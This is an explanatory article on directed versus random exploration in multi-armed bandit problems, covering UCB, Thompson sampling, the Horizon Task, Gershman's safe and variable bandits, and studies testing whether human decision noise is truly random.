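# Directed and random exploration in people, and what they suggest for artificial agents

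## What are directed and random exploration?

Directed exploration and random exploration are two ways in which people, animals and computer programs look for something better than the best option they know. Exploitation means choosing the option that currently looks best, such as going back to a favourite restaurant. Exploration means trying another option to learn about it, such as a new restaurant, at the risk of a worse dinner. In directed exploration, the chooser leans towards the option they know less about. In random exploration, their choices become more variable when exploring is useful, without being aimed at any particular option. *Balancing exploration and exploitation with information and randomization* (Wilson, Bonawitz and colleagues, 2021) reviews the evidence that many organisms do both.

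The value of exploring depends on the horizon, which is the number of remaining choices that new information could help with. *Random Exploration is Random* (Luo, Xiong and colleagues, 2026) gives the example of a visitor to a new city. Discovering a good dish tonight gains her little if she leaves tomorrow, but if she is staying for several months, she can order it again many times.

### The two-armed bandit

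The standard model of the problem is the two-armed bandit, named after "one-armed bandit", an old nickname for the slot machine. A player faces two machines. Each has its own average payout, which the player does not know, and individual payouts vary around it. On every turn the player chooses one machine and sees only what that machine pays. The player aims to win as much as possible in total over all the turns.

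A two-turn case can be solved by hand. Suppose the player knows that machine 1 pays a dollar half the time, but knows nothing about machine 2. Every payout rate for machine 2 from 0 to 100% is then equally likely, so its expected payout is also 50 cents. If only one turn remains, the machines are equally good. If two remain, the player should start with machine 2. If it pays, the estimate of its payout rate rises to two thirds and the player stays with it. If it doesn't, the estimate falls to one third and the player switches to machine 1. The second turn is then worth an average of ½ × 66.7 + ½ × 50, or 58.3 cents, compared with 50 cents if the player starts with machine 1.

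The 8.3-cent difference is an information bonus, the value in reward units that a chooser adds to the more informative option. Averbeck (2015), in *Theory of Choice in Bandit, Information Sampling and Foraging Tasks*, attributes such bonuses to uncertainty about the option, the length of the horizon and the freedom to switch back. In the two-turn case, removing any one of these reduces the bonus to zero.

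The same method, called backward induction, solves longer games. The player works out the value of the last turn in every state of knowledge they could have reached, then the turn before, and so on back to the present. But the number of states can become very large. For two machines that either pay or don't, a state is a count of each machine's successes and failures, and a game of fifty turns has about 316,000 states, which a laptop can handle. With ten machines, there are about 160 quadrillion. Choosing optimally means averaging over all possible futures, which Feng, Wang and colleagues (2021), in *The dynamics of explore–exploit decisions*, think is surely beyond any brain.

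The statistician John Gittins published a famous shortcut in 1979. For each machine alone, the player works out the fixed salary that would leave them indifferent between continuing to play it and retiring on that salary for good. The player should then pull the machine with the highest break-even salary. *Not all uncertainty is alike* (Piray, 2026) proves that, for bell-shaped payouts, this salary is the machine's estimated average plus an information bonus. But the shortcut requires an endless game in which future rewards lose value at a constant rate, and machines that don't change while nobody plays them. *Regret Analysis of the Finite-Horizon Gittins Index Strategy for Multi-Armed Bandits* (2015) notes that Gittins' result does not carry over to a game with a fixed number of turns. If unplayed machines do change, finding the exact solution is PSPACE-hard, and nobody has an efficient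 general method for such problems. In practice, people and programs therefore use simpler rules.

### Uncertainty, outcome variability and stakes

Writers on this subject use "risk" and "uncertainty" for several different things, and much confusion comes from running them together.

One kind of uncertainty is not knowing an option's average payoff. The standard error of the estimate measures it, and it shrinks each time the chooser tries the option. Another kind is outcome variability, which is how much an option's results vary even when its average is known. Economists often call this risk. If a player knows that a coin is fair and pays 100 for heads and nothing for tails, more flips won't teach them anything about its average of 50, but they still can't predict each result. In machine learning, the first kind is called epistemic uncertainty, which more information can reduce, and the second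 is called aleatoric uncertainty, which it can't. *Gamifying optimization* (2021) draws the parallel with the psychological work.

When a chooser is equally unsure about the averages of two options, trying the one with noisier results teaches less, though it is easy to assume the opposite. Suppose the standard error is 8 points on each average, but single results have a standard deviation of 2 for the first option and 20 for the second. One try cuts the standard error to about 1.9 for the first option but only to about 7.4 for the second. Piray proves that, for a given amount of current uncertainty, the optimal information bonus never rises as results get noisier. The popular rules for exploring use only the current uncertainty, so they would treat the two options alike.

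The stakes of a choice are how much it can gain or lose, including irreversible harm. Mahajan and Seymour (2026), in *Natural and engineered safe reinforcement learning*, point out that some mistakes are severe enough to rule out any further learning. Two bandits can have the same average, spread of results and number of past tries but different stakes, if a loss costs a few pennies on one and causes a broken bone on the other. The standard error doesn't measure this difference. Neither does the variance, which counts a gain the same as an equally large loss. Safe exploration means learning about an unknown environment while keeping harm within a limit. It is a response to stakes, and a chooser can need it even when outcomes vary little.

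### Four rules for choosing

The usual rules all start by estimating each option's average reward, written Q. In the simplest case, Q is the mean of the option's results so far. The greedy rule always picks the option with the highest Q and never explores on purpose. One unlucky first result can therefore lead someone following it to never try the better option again.

Epsilon-greedy choice is the smallest fix for purely greedy choice. With probability 1 − ε, the chooser takes the option with the highest Q, and with probability ε, it picks at random from all the options (or, in some versions, all but the best). The random pick doesn't favor better options, so one that has done terribly is as likely to be picked as a close second.

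Softmax choice makes the better-looking options more likely. For two options A and B,

P(choose B) = exp(Q(B)/τ) / ( exp(Q(A)/τ) + exp(Q(B)/τ) )

where τ, the temperature, sets how random the choice is. Near zero the rule becomes greedy, and at very high temperatures it becomes a coin toss. Adding random noise to each value and taking the larger total can produce the same pattern, which is why psychologists speak of decision noise: the variability of choice that a fitted model leaves unexplained.

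Both epsilon-greedy and softmax explore at random, and neither tracks how well the chooser knows each option. With a fixed ε or τ, though, the level of noise is constant, and psychologists call noise random exploration only when it increases as exploring becomes more useful.

The upper confidence bound, or UCB, is the standard directed rule. Writing σ for the standard error of an option's estimate, the chooser takes the option with the highest

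Q + θσ

where θ sets the size of the bonus. Nothing here is random. An option that the chooser has rarely tried has a large σ and so gets the benefit of the doubt, and the bonus melts away as the tries accumulate. What matters is relative uncertainty, how much less the chooser knows about one option than about another.

Thompson sampling uses the same σ differently. The chooser draws one plausible value for each option from current beliefs about its average, and takes the option with the highest draw. Where beliefs are bell-shaped and there are two options, the chance of taking B is

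P(choose B) = Φ( (Q(B) − Q(A)) / √(σ(A)² + σ(B)²) )

where Φ is the cumulative normal distribution, the share of a bell curve lying below a given point. The square root in the denominator measures total uncertainty, how little the chooser knows about both options together. When it is large, the draws scatter widely and the choices become more random. So Thompson sampling is random exploration that adjusts itself, with no separate dial for the noise.

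Wang, Lak and colleagues (2024), in *Dopamine encoding of novelty facilitates efficient uncertainty-driven exploration*, offer a test for telling the two kinds apart. With two options, only a directed rule can make the option with the lower estimated average the more likely choice. A random rule pulls choices towards an even split but never past it. Wang, Lak and colleagues warn that Thompson sampling can favour an option with a lower average once there are more than two options. For example, if a chooser knows that two options average almost exactly 60, and believes that a third averages 59 with a standard error of 8, the draw for the third exceeds 60 about 45% of the time. The other two share the remaining 55%, so the option with the lowest average is chosen most often. Lopsided beliefs can produce the same effect even with two options. The match between Thompson sampling and random exploration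 therefore holds only for two options with bell-shaped beliefs, the case that many experiments use.

### One choice under each rule

Suppose option A has averaged 60 points over nine tries, and option B scored 55 on its only try. Single results have a standard deviation of 8 points, the figure Feng and colleagues give for the Horizon Task, a widely used laboratory bandit. Dividing 8 by the square root of the number of tries gives standard errors of 2.7 points for A and 8 points for B.

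A greedy chooser takes A. An epsilon-greedy chooser with ε at 0.1 takes A in 95% of choices and B in 5%. A UCB chooser that adds a bonus of one standard error scores A at 62.7 and B at 63, so it takes B every time. With a bonus below about 0.94 standard errors, it would take A instead.

Softmax with a temperature of 5 gives B a probability of 1/(1 + e), about 27%. If the chooser starts with flat priors, regarding every average as equally plausible before the first try, the total uncertainty in Thompson sampling is 8.4 points. The gap of 5 points is 0.59 times that, which gives B a probability of about 28%.

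An observer would need to see a very large number of choices to tell 27% from 28%, but the two rules produce these figures in different ways. Softmax uses the averages and a temperature set by hand, while Thompson sampling uses the averages and the number of tries. Changing how often the chooser has tried each option, while keeping the averages at 60 and 55, would distinguish the two rules.

| Tries of A | Tries of B | UCB (bonus of one standard error) | Softmax (temperature 5) | Thompson sampling |
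|---|---|---|---|---|
| 9 | 1 | takes B (62.7 against 63) | B in 27% of choices | B in 28% |
| 1 | 9 | takes A (68 against 57.7) | B in 27% | B in 28% |
| 1 | 1 | takes A (68 against 63) | B in 27% | B in 33% |
| 9 | 9 | takes A (62.7 against 57.7) | B in 27% | B in 9% |

Swapping the number of tries between A and B reverses the relative uncertainty but leaves the total unchanged, so the UCB choice flips and the Thompson rate stays the same. Going from one try each to nine tries each lowers the total uncertainty but keeps the relative uncertainty at zero, so the Thompson rate drops from 33% to 9% and the UCB choice doesn't change. Neither change affects the softmax choice probabilities.

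People may well mix the rules, and a common model of human choice feeds UCB values into a softmax. In the first row of the table, with the same bonus and a temperature of 5, this mixture chooses B about 52% of the time, while neither random rule could choose B more than half the time.

*Program-Based Strategy Induction for Reinforcement Learning* (2024) observes that the optimal solution to a bandit is deterministic. An ideal chooser therefore has no use for noise, which makes it harder to explain why people add more of it when the horizon is long. The usual explanation is that noise is a way to explore that takes little computation, as Luo and colleagues describe it. Noise also keeps a chooser from getting stuck on a familiar second-best option. Wang and Wilson (2026), in *Separating random and deterministic sources of computational noise in explore-exploit decisions*, say that random exploration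 can come close to optimal performance if the chooser gets the details right. There is also some evidence that combining directed and random exploration helps. Tomov, Truong and colleagues (2020), in *Dissociable neural correlates of uncertainty underlie different exploration strategies*, fitted several rules to the choices of 31 people and then simulated each rule on the bandits those people had played. A hybrid of UCB and Thompson sampling earned more than either alone, and each of those earned more than softmax. This result comes from one family of two-armed games, so it doesn't show that the hybrid is best in general.

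### From medical trials to psychology

The oldest of these rules came from medicine. In 1933 William Thompson considered two treatments with unknown success rates and worked out the probability that one was better, given the successes and failures so far. He wanted to put more patients on the treatment that was probably better while the evidence was still coming in. *Celebrating 70* (2012), an interview with the statistician Don Berry, quotes Thompson's hope for "a considerable saving of individuals otherwise sacrificed to the inferior treatment". Berry adds that Thompson spoke of fixing the fraction of patients who get each treatment and never quite said to assign them at random with that probability, so the random draw that now defines Thompson sampling is partly a later interpretation.

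The idea then went unused for a long time. Herbert Robbins set out the general bandit problem in 1952, apparently without knowing of Thompson's work, and in 1985 he and Tze Leung Lai proved the first limits on how well any rule can do. Two groups developed UCB independently in 1995. Technology companies rediscovered Thompson sampling in the 2000s, according to *Some Bayesian Perspectives on Clinical Trials* (2026), and used it to allocate web traffic, where a bad choice loses some advertising revenue.

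Psychologists had meanwhile been using softmax to describe human choice, on the view that people choose options roughly in proportion to their value. They borrowed more from machine learning when they began to ask whether people also respond to what they don't know. *Humans use directed and random exploration to solve the explore-exploit dilemma* (2014), by Robert Wilson and colleagues, introduced the Horizon Task and concluded that people can control both their information seeking and the variability of their choices, and use both to explore. Later work by Samuel Gershman and others linked directed exploration to UCB and random exploration to Thompson sampling.

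Thompson and Robbins proposed rules for how one ought to choose, but psychologists use such rules to describe how people actually choose, for example by fitting UCB to a participant's data. Fox, Dan and colleagues (2020) point out in *Exploration* that calling a choice exploratory assumes the participant keeps a running estimate of each option's value, because the researcher has to know which option the participant thought was best. Some learning methods account well for behaviour in bandit-like tasks without keeping such estimates, and it isn't clear what would count as exploring for a person who learned that way.

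## How do experiments tell the two apart?

In an ordinary bandit, the same choice can look like directed or random exploration. Suppose a player has tried one machine seven times, averaging 60 points, and another twice, averaging 50. If individual results have a standard deviation of 8 points, the standard errors of her estimates are 3.0 and 5.7. If she then picks the second machine, she may want to learn more about it, or her choice may just be noisy. We can't tell which from the choice alone, because the machine she knows less about also looks worse.

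In a typical experiment, people learn only about the options they choose, and they try to choose good ones, so they learn more about good options than bad ones. Zajkowski, Kossut and Wilson (2017), in *A causal role for right frontopolar cortex in directed, but not random, exploration*, call this the reward-information confound. They point out that some brain researchers had counted a choice as exploratory when the player took the more informative option, while others had counted choices of the lower-value option. In most tasks these are largely the same choices, so neither group could tell which kind of exploration it had measured.

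Including both value and uncertainty in a statistical model solves only part of the problem, because the two are correlated and their separate effects are hard to estimate. The researcher also has to guess what the player thinks each machine is worth. Zajkowski and colleagues found that players gave too much weight to the most recent results. A model that used plain averages would get such a player's estimates slightly wrong, and some of the effect of value could then look like an effect of uncertainty.

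Robert Wilson and colleagues avoided the confound by controlling what players know before their first free choice. Samuel Gershman avoided it by making some machines easier to learn about than others.

### The Horizon Task

In the Horizon Task of *Humans use directed and random exploration to solve the explore-exploit dilemma*, a player plays many short games, each with two new slot machines. Both machines' payouts vary by the same amount, but one has a higher average. *Pupil size response within direct and random exploration and exploitation behaviors* (2026) uses a version in which one machine averages 40 or 60 points and the other's average differs by 4, 8, 12, 20 or 30 points.

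A game goes like this:

1. The player sees from the length of the machines on the screen whether the game has five choices or ten.
2. For the first four choices, a green square marks the machine she must play. In an equal game, written [2 2], she plays each machine twice. In an unequal game, written [1 3], she plays one machine once and the other three times.
3. She then chooses freely, once in a short game and six times in a long one.
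4. The researcher compares short and long games on the first free choice only.

The instructed choices break the link between value and information because the experimenter decides which machine the player sees three times, whether or not it is the better one. Zajkowski and colleagues found almost no correlation in their data, at the first free choice, between which machine was better and which one the player had tried more often. A strong correlation appeared soon afterwards, as players began to favour the better machine, so the main analysis leaves out the later choices.

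There is some evidence that players think more about their first free choice than about the instructed ones. Feng and colleagues found that players took about 0.4 seconds over most of the instructed choices and about 0.7 seconds over the first free one. Players were also slower when the two machines had paid similar amounts.

This design requires many games because each game, even one with ten choices, provides only one choice for the main analysis. In *The dynamics of explore-exploit decisions suggest a threshold mechanism* (2025), players spent 30 to 45 minutes on 16 practice games and 128 test games. If the four combinations of game length and information were equally common, each person made only 32 usable choices per combination, which affects how reliably the task can score an individual.

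### Why compare short and long games?

In a short game, the player makes only one free choice, so she can't use anything she learns from it. In a long game, she has five more choices in which to use what she learns from the first. Nothing else differs at that first choice, so a change in behaviour there between short and long games is a response to the horizon, the number of choices left.

The short games also provide a baseline. Some people like unfamiliar options whether or not they can use the information, and others avoid them. People also differ in how consistently they choose. *The effect of atomoxetine on random and directed exploration in humans* (2017) explains that taking account of choices at horizon 1 controls for both differences.

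Researchers can measure these changes by counting choices. *Temporal discounting correlates with directed exploration but not with random exploration* (Sadeghiyeh, Wang and colleagues, 2020) defines directed exploration as how much more often people choose the more informative machine in long unequal games than in short ones. Random exploration is how much more often they choose the worse-looking machine in long equal games than in short ones. In equal games both machines are equally informative, so a player gains no extra information by picking the worse-looking one.

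Among the 82 students, choices of the worse machine rose from 28.8% in short games to 35.5% in long ones. Choices of the more informative machine rose from 51.5% to 54.9%, which was not statistically significant (p = 0.084). Fifty-seven students showed some random exploration, but only 47 showed directed exploration, not many more than the 41 expected if increases and decreases were equally likely.

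One drawback of subtracting a baseline is that the difference can shrink because the baseline has gone up. Sadeghiyeh and colleagues tested whether people who care less about future rewards also explore less. They asked their students to choose between pairs such as $11 today and $30 in a week. Those who preferred the quick money did show less directed exploration, but apparently because they chose the less-known machine more often in short games, where the information was useless. Their choices in long games did not account for the link.

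### The choice model

The original analysis also fitted a model to each player's choices. In the form that Zajkowski and colleagues use, it is

P(choose left) = 1 / ( 1 + exp( −(ΔR + A·ΔI + B) / σ ) )

Here ΔR is the left machine's average payout so far minus the right machine's. ΔI is +1 if the left machine is the more informative one, −1 if the right machine is, and 0 in an equal game. A is the information bonus, in points. B is the side bias, a preference for the left machine regardless of its payouts. σ is the scale of the decision noise, and is unrelated to the standard error that σ stood for in the previous section. The model is a softmax with a bonus added, and σ acts as the temperature.

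Published noise values are not always directly comparable with the noise scale in the formula above. Feng and colleagues write the denominator as √2·σ, so a noise scale of 8 here corresponds to a σ of about 5.7 in their formula.

In an invented example with no side bias, the more informative machine in an unequal game has paid 5 points less than the other. In short games, the player has no information bonus and a noise scale of 5, so she chooses the informative machine with probability 1/(1 + exp(5/5)), or 27%. In long games, her bonus and noise scale are both 8. The bonus puts the informative machine effectively 3 points ahead, so she chooses it with probability 1/(1 + exp(−3/8)), or 59%.

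Both changes contribute to the rise from 27% to 59%. If only the noise had increased, she would have chosen the informative machine 35% of the time. If only the bonus had increased, she would have chosen it 65% of the time, more than with both changes. Once the bonus has put the informative machine ahead, extra noise makes her choose it less often.

In an equal game, neither machine is more informative, so the bonus doesn't apply. If one machine has given 5 points less than the other, the same change in noise makes the player choose it 35% of the time instead of 27%.

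A researcher sees only the choices and has to infer the bonus and the noise scale, σ, from them. A bonus of 8 with a noise scale of 8 fits the 59% from the long unequal games, but so do a bonus of 6.9 with a noise scale of 5 and a bonus of 12.5 with a noise scale of 20. The researcher can find σ from the equal games, where the player chose the lower-paying machine 35% of the time at a gap of 5 points. This means that 5/σ is ln(0.65/0.35), or 0.62, so σ is about 8. In the unequal games, ln(0.59/0.41) is 0.36, and multiplying by 8 gives 2.9 points. The player treated the informative machine as 2.9 points better although it had paid 5 points less, so her bonus was 7.9, or 8 without the rounding.

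This calculation assumes that the noise is the same in equal and unequal games. The published fits instead estimate it separately for each, which is possible because the gap between the machines varies from game to game. Plotting how often a player chooses the informative machine against how far it is ahead or behind gives an S-shaped curve. Noise flattens the curve, and the bonus moves it sideways, so a player with a bonus of 8 is undecided when the informative machine is 8 points behind.

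Simple counts of choices can't separate the two as cleanly, but they are less misleading than the single-gap example suggests. Across all the unequal games, the informative machine is ahead about as often as it is behind, so noise alone leaves its overall share of choices at 50%. If the gaps are 4, 8, 12, 20 and 30 points in each direction, the invented player chooses it 50% of the time in short games and 63% in long ones, and the rise above 50% is due to the bonus.

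### What the Horizon Task found

In the 2014 experiment, both the information bonus and the decision noise were larger when six choices remained than when only one did. Feng and colleagues report the same pattern in 46 people. The bonus increased with the horizon (t = 6.53), and the noise increased in both unequal games (t = 7.66) and equal games (t = 5.78). For a sample of this size, a t of 6.53 means that the average increase in the bonus was about as large as the standard deviation of that increase across people.

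For the counts that Sadeghiyeh and colleagues used, the average increase was only about a fifth of that standard deviation for directed exploration and about two fifths for random exploration. This comparison is rough because fitted parameters and raw counts are different measures. Still, the evidence that groups show directed exploration on average in the Horizon Task is stronger than the evidence that nearly everyone does.

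The size of the bonus also depends on what players expect before they see any results. Suppose a player starts each game expecting 60 points and gives that expectation as much weight as one real result. If both machines then average 40 points, she will estimate 50 for the machine she has played once and 45 for the one she has played three times. A researcher using a model that leaves out her starting expectation would measure this 5-point preference for the less-known machine as an information bonus, even if she has no interest in learning.

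Zajkowski and colleagues found this problem when they fitted a model that included the starting expectation. A higher expectation and a larger bonus explained the choices about equally well, so a higher estimate of one came with a lower estimate of the other. The difference in bonus between long and short games was much less affected. Comparing long and short games should therefore remove most of the problem, unless people are more optimistic at the start of long games. More instructed choices would also help, since starting expectations matter less as people see more results.

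The noise estimate, σ, doesn't identify what makes choices variable. Feng and colleagues model a decision as evidence that builds up until it reaches a threshold. Choices become more variable if the threshold is lower or if the difference in reward has less influence on the evidence. In the simplest version of their model, halving either the threshold or that influence doubles σ and produces the same choice curve. "Random" therefore describes only a pattern in the choices, and researchers have since used data from 1,392 people to examine how random that pattern is.

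### Gershman's safe and variable machines

The upper confidence bound responds to relative uncertainty and Thompson sampling to total uncertainty, so an experiment that changes one kind of uncertainty but not the other should show which rule people follow. Gershman (2018) describes such a bandit in *Uncertainty and exploration* and reports that people use both directed and random exploration.

Gershman and Greshake Tzovaras, in *Dopaminergic genes are associated with both directed and random exploration* (2018), repeated the experiment with 116 people, who each played 30 games of ten choices. Every machine was labelled either S (safe), meaning it paid the same amount every time within a game, or R (risky), meaning its payouts varied around a fixed average with a standard deviation of 4 points. The averages for both kinds came from the same bell curve, centred on zero with a standard deviation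 of 10, so players couldn't tell from the labels which machine was better.

The labels matter because a player learns more from one try of a safe machine than from one try of a variable machine. Before she has tried either kind, she is equally unsure about both. After one try, she knows exactly how many points a safe machine gives, but even an ideal learner's estimate of a variable machine's average would still have a standard error of about 3.7 points.

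When one machine is variable and the other is safe, the player is less sure about the variable one. Swapping their positions reverses the relative uncertainty without changing the total. A directed explorer will lean towards whichever machine is variable. On a graph of how often she picks machine 1 against its lead over machine 2, the curve shifts up when machine 1 is variable and down when machine 2 is.

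Comparing choices between two variable machines with choices between two safe ones changes the total uncertainty instead. If the player has tried both machines in a pair equally often, the relative uncertainty is zero for both pairs. Someone who explores at random in Gershman's sense will choose less consistently between the variable machines than between the safe ones, so her curve will be flatter.

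Gershman and Greshake Tzovaras found both effects in almost 35,000 choices. Swapping the variable and safe machines shifted the curve (F = 40.5, p < 0.001) without clearly changing its slope (p = 0.08). Replacing two safe machines with two variable ones flattened the curve (F = 71.7, p < 0.001) without significantly shifting it (p = 0.25).

Tomov and colleagues used the same design with 31 people in a brain scanner. They again found a clear shift (F = 21.0, p = 0.000005). The change in slope went in the predicted direction but was not significant (p = 0.07), which they attributed to the small sample.

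### The regression behind it

Besides comparing types of game, Gershman's approach predicts each choice with a formula:

P(choose 1) = Φ( w₁·V + w₂·RU + w₃·V/TU )

V is the estimated value of machine 1 minus that of machine 2. RU is the relative uncertainty, the standard error for machine 1 minus that for machine 2. TU is the total uncertainty, the denominator in the formula for Thompson sampling. Φ is again the cumulative normal distribution. The weights w₁, w₂ and w₃ are fitted to people's choices.

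Each weight represents a different choice strategy. With only w₁, the model is close to softmax. Adding w₂ makes it UCB with noise, and the w₃ term represents Thompson sampling.

Tomov and colleagues estimated the weights at 0.166, 0.175 and 0.005, all reliably above zero. Suppose machine 1 looks 2 points worse than machine 2. If machine 1 is variable, with a standard error of 3.7 points, and machine 2 is safe and fully known, the formula gives a 62% chance of choosing machine 1. If machine 1 is the safe one and machine 2 is variable, the chance drops to 16%. Almost all of that difference comes from relative uncertainty.

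The evidence for the total-uncertainty term is weaker than its statistical significance suggests. Once a player has tried a safe machine, no uncertainty about it remains, so Gershman and Greshake Tzovaras gave safe machines a variance of 0.00001 to avoid dividing by zero. A 5-point difference between two safe machines that the player has tried therefore makes V/TU about 1,100. For two variable machines tried once each, the same difference makes it about 1. The term mostly separates pairs of fully known safe machines from all other pairs, so it can hardly show whether people respond to finer degrees of uncertainty.

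The model comparison is consistent with this interpretation. On a scale of fit where higher is better, a model with value alone scored 0.245. Adding relative uncertainty raised the score to 0.317, and then adding the total-uncertainty term raised it only to 0.332. Standard criteria that penalise extra parameters still strongly favoured the full model. The total-uncertainty term on its own scored 0.075.

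Another possible explanation for the flatter curve is that people learn less accurately about machines whose payouts vary. Gershman and Greshake Tzovaras raise this possibility and treat the success of the V/TU term as evidence against it. But poorer learning about variable machines would also make choices between two safe machines look unusually consistent, and the V/TU term mostly captures that consistency.

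A taste for gambling could also explain the shift towards variable machines. A player who enjoys gambling might prefer a machine marked R even when she has nothing left to learn about it. In the Horizon Task, both machines have equally variable payouts, and the short games reveal any liking for the unfamiliar, but Gershman's design has no condition in which information is useless from the start. Following the bias over a game can help. A bias that fades as the player learns points to exploration, while one that persists points to a taste for variable outcomes.

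The approach also works when uncertainty comes from volatility, meaning that payouts can change over time. In *Trait somatic anxiety is associated with reduced directed exploration*, Fan, Gershman and Phelps studied 985 people across two experiments of this kind and found that people's choices were sensitive to relative uncertainty, total uncertainty and value difference. They call the last of these "undirected" exploration, to distinguish it from random exploration.

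### Two meanings of random exploration

Researchers who use the Horizon Task define random exploration as the extra noise in people's decisions when more choices remain. Gershman and Greshake Tzovaras use the term only for the effect of total uncertainty on the randomness of choices. The same person can therefore count as exploring randomly under one definition but not the other.

Someone who follows Thompson sampling exactly explores at random by Gershman's definition, but her random exploration score on the Horizon Task is zero. In an equal game, she has seen two results from each machine. With a flat prior, the standard error for each machine is 5.7 points and the total uncertainty is 8 points, whether she has one choice left or six. If the machines are 5 points apart, she therefore picks the worse one 27% of the time in both short and long games.

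Conversely, a player might ignore uncertainty and become less consistent whenever many choices remain. She would score highly on the Horizon Task. In Gershman's games, she would be equally inconsistent with safe and variable pairs at the same point in a game, so comparing the pairs would not reveal this change.

Directed exploration has a milder version of the same problem. Someone who adds a fixed bonus for each point of uncertainty prefers the less-known machine equally in short and long games. This preference counts as directed exploration in Gershman's task but as a baseline preference in the Horizon Task.

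| How the player chooses | Horizon Task shows | Gershman's task shows |
|---|---|---|
| Constant noise, no response to uncertainty | neither kind | neither kind |
| Noise that rises with the horizon | random | neither kind, at the same turn |
| UCB with a fixed bonus and constant noise | neither kind | directed |
| Thompson sampling | neither kind | random |
| Uncertainty bonus that rises with the horizon | directed | directed |

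The Horizon Task varies how long the player can use new information while holding her knowledge fixed. Gershman compares different types of game at the same point in a ten-choice game, so that only what the player can know varies. His choice-by-choice regression separates these two factors less well, because uncertainty and the number of remaining choices both fall during a game. If people become more consistent because the game is nearly over, that change can partly appear in the regression as an effect of having learned more.

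*Model-based exploration is measurable across tasks but not linked to personality* (2025) lists a two-armed bandit and the Horizon Task among the most commonly used tasks of this kind. A person's scores on the two need not agree, even if both tasks measure without error. A drug that makes people respond more strongly to total uncertainty could increase random exploration in Gershman's task without changing the Horizon Task score.

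## Is random exploration really random, and are there other kinds?

Decision noise is whatever variability a fitted model leaves unexplained, so calling it random may only mean that nobody has found the rule behind it. Wang and Wilson give the example of a diner who avoids her favourite restaurant whenever she sees a former partner going in. She is following a rule, but a researcher who recorded only the restaurants and her choices would see her occasionally eat elsewhere for no apparent reason, and would attribute this to noise.

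The same could happen in the Horizon Task. Players might favour whichever machine paid more on its latest turn, a rule that the standard choice model leaves out. If they relied on this rule more when many choices remained, the model's fitted noise would rise with the horizon and they would seem to explore at random.

### The same game twice

If a player's rule depends only on what she sees in a game, she should make the same choice whenever she sees the same game. Wang and Wilson tested this by repeating games in the Horizon Task, with the same four instructed choices and payouts. The repeats came several minutes later so that players wouldn't notice them. The students played an average of about 154 games each, including about 65 repeated pairs. Wang and Wilson dropped 15 of the 80 students because their last choices in long games were not clearly better than chance. Keeping them in did not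 change the main results.

If all the variability came from rules about what was on the screen, players would never change their minds between the two games. If it were all random, the two choices would be independent. A player who picks the worse-looking machine with probability p could then be inconsistent in two ways, worse then better or better then worse, so

P(inconsistent) = 2p(1 − p)

If p is 30%, the expected inconsistency is 42%. But p depends on the game, because a player will often pick a machine that is 2 points behind and rarely one that is 20 points behind. Suppose p is 10% in half the games and 50% in the other half. The average is still 30%, but the expected inconsistency is the average of 18% and 50%, or 34%. Anyone who expected 42% would wrongly conclude that a hidden rule was making the player more consistent. Wang and Wilson therefore apply the formula separately to each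 combination of payout gap and information condition, then average the results, weighted by how often each combination occurs.

Players were inconsistent less often than pure randomness predicts, in short and long games and in equal and unequal ones, but their rate of inconsistency was still well above zero. They were also inconsistent more often in long games than in short ones, so at least some of the extra variability in long games does not come from the stimulus (the choices and payouts the player has just seen).

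To estimate how much comes from each source, Wang and Wilson split the noise in the choice model in two:

ΔQ = ΔR + A·ΔI + B + n_det + n_ran

ΔQ is one machine's overall lead over the other, and the player chooses whichever machine is ahead. The first three terms are the payout gap, the information bonus and the side bias. The stimulus-driven noise, n_det, is the same in both copies of a game, while the random noise, n_ran, takes a new value each time. Stimulus-driven noise made up 14% of the total variance, with a 95% interval from 5% to 29%. Wang and Wilson conclude that at least 14% of the variability is stimulus-driven, so at most 86% is random.

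The 86% is an upper limit because n_ran includes everything that differed between the two playings. Where the player was looking, whether she was fidgeting and what she remembered of earlier games could all have predictable effects on her choice. The 14% is a less certain lower limit than "at least" suggests, since its interval reaches down to 5%. But when Wang and Wilson simulated players with known amounts of noise, their method recovered only about 68% of the standard deviation of the stimulus-driven part. A rough correction for this would raise the stimulus-driven share from 14% to about a quarter.

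### Can a more flexible model find the rule?

A model flexible enough to learn a missing rule should predict choices better than one that leaves it out. Luo and colleagues tested this idea with neural networks, programs that can learn complex patterns from examples. They pooled earlier Horizon Task data from 1,392 people aged 10 to 74, who had played 169,376 games in total. They trained seven kinds of network to predict the first free choice, then checked their predictions on games held back from training.

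The gap in prediction accuracy between short and long games can help show whether the extra variability in long games is random. If a player picks the worse machine at random 35% of the time, even a perfect model can predict her choices only 65% of the time. More randomness in long games therefore makes them harder for any model to predict. If the extra variability comes from a hidden rule instead, a network that learns the rule should improve most on the long games, and the gap should shrink.

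The table gives the share of choices predicted correctly, with the networks' figures averaged across designs. Rounding makes some gaps 0.1 larger or smaller than the difference between the figures beside them.

| Data | Standard model: short, long | Gap | Networks: short, long | Gap |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Everyone pooled | 80.7%, 73.2% | 7.5 points | 81.1%, 73.1% | 8.0 points |
| Individuals identified | 79.9%, 73.7% | 6.1 points | 81.9%, 75.9% | 6.0 points |
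| First games only | 88.1%, 76.7% | 11.3 points | 82.8%, 75.3% | 7.5 points |

When individuals were identified, the networks gained about 2 points on both kinds of game. They captured patterns that the standard model misses, but those patterns were no more common in long games than in short ones, so the gap between the two barely changed.

In first games the gap did shrink, because the networks' accuracy fell further below the standard model's on short games (5.3 points) than on long ones (1.4 points). Luo and colleagues take the smaller gap as a sign that the networks recovered some structure in the long-game choices, but the accuracies don't support that, since the networks predicted both kinds of game worse than the standard model did. Each person has only one first game, so the networks had few examples to learn from.

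Two further analyses are weaker evidence against hidden rules than they may seem. In one, the networks carried over information from a player's earlier games, and a gap of 5.4 points remained. But this included only the instructed choices and their payouts, so the networks could not learn a habit such as switching sides after a free choice that went badly. The other analysis followed players through the long games. Their choices became more predictable toward the end, as expected if they explored less, but even the last choice was harder to predict than the single free choice in a short game. By that last choice, though, the player had seen five more payouts, while the network had only the four instructed ones and its own earlier predictions.

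The discussion in *Random Exploration is Random* is more cautious than the title. Luo and colleagues write that the remaining difference "does not by itself establish irreducible stochasticity", and they suggest recording eye movements, fidgeting, pupil size and heart rate to see how much more becomes predictable.

This result is compatible with a stimulus-driven share of 14% or more, because a network can learn only rules that show up across many examples, and each person played about 120 games. Repeating a game can reveal the effect of a rule that only one person follows, even if no one can identify the rule.

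### A weaker pull from rewards

Even if most of the extra variability is random, it could arise because the brain's processing becomes noisier, because the player settles for less evidence before choosing, or because the payouts influence her less.

Feng and colleagues used response times to separate some of these possibilities. In their model, a player decides when the evidence reaches a threshold, so lowering the threshold makes her decide faster. If the payout gap affects the evidence less, the evidence builds up more slowly and she takes longer to decide. Players were generally slower in long games, which suggests that payouts influenced them less.

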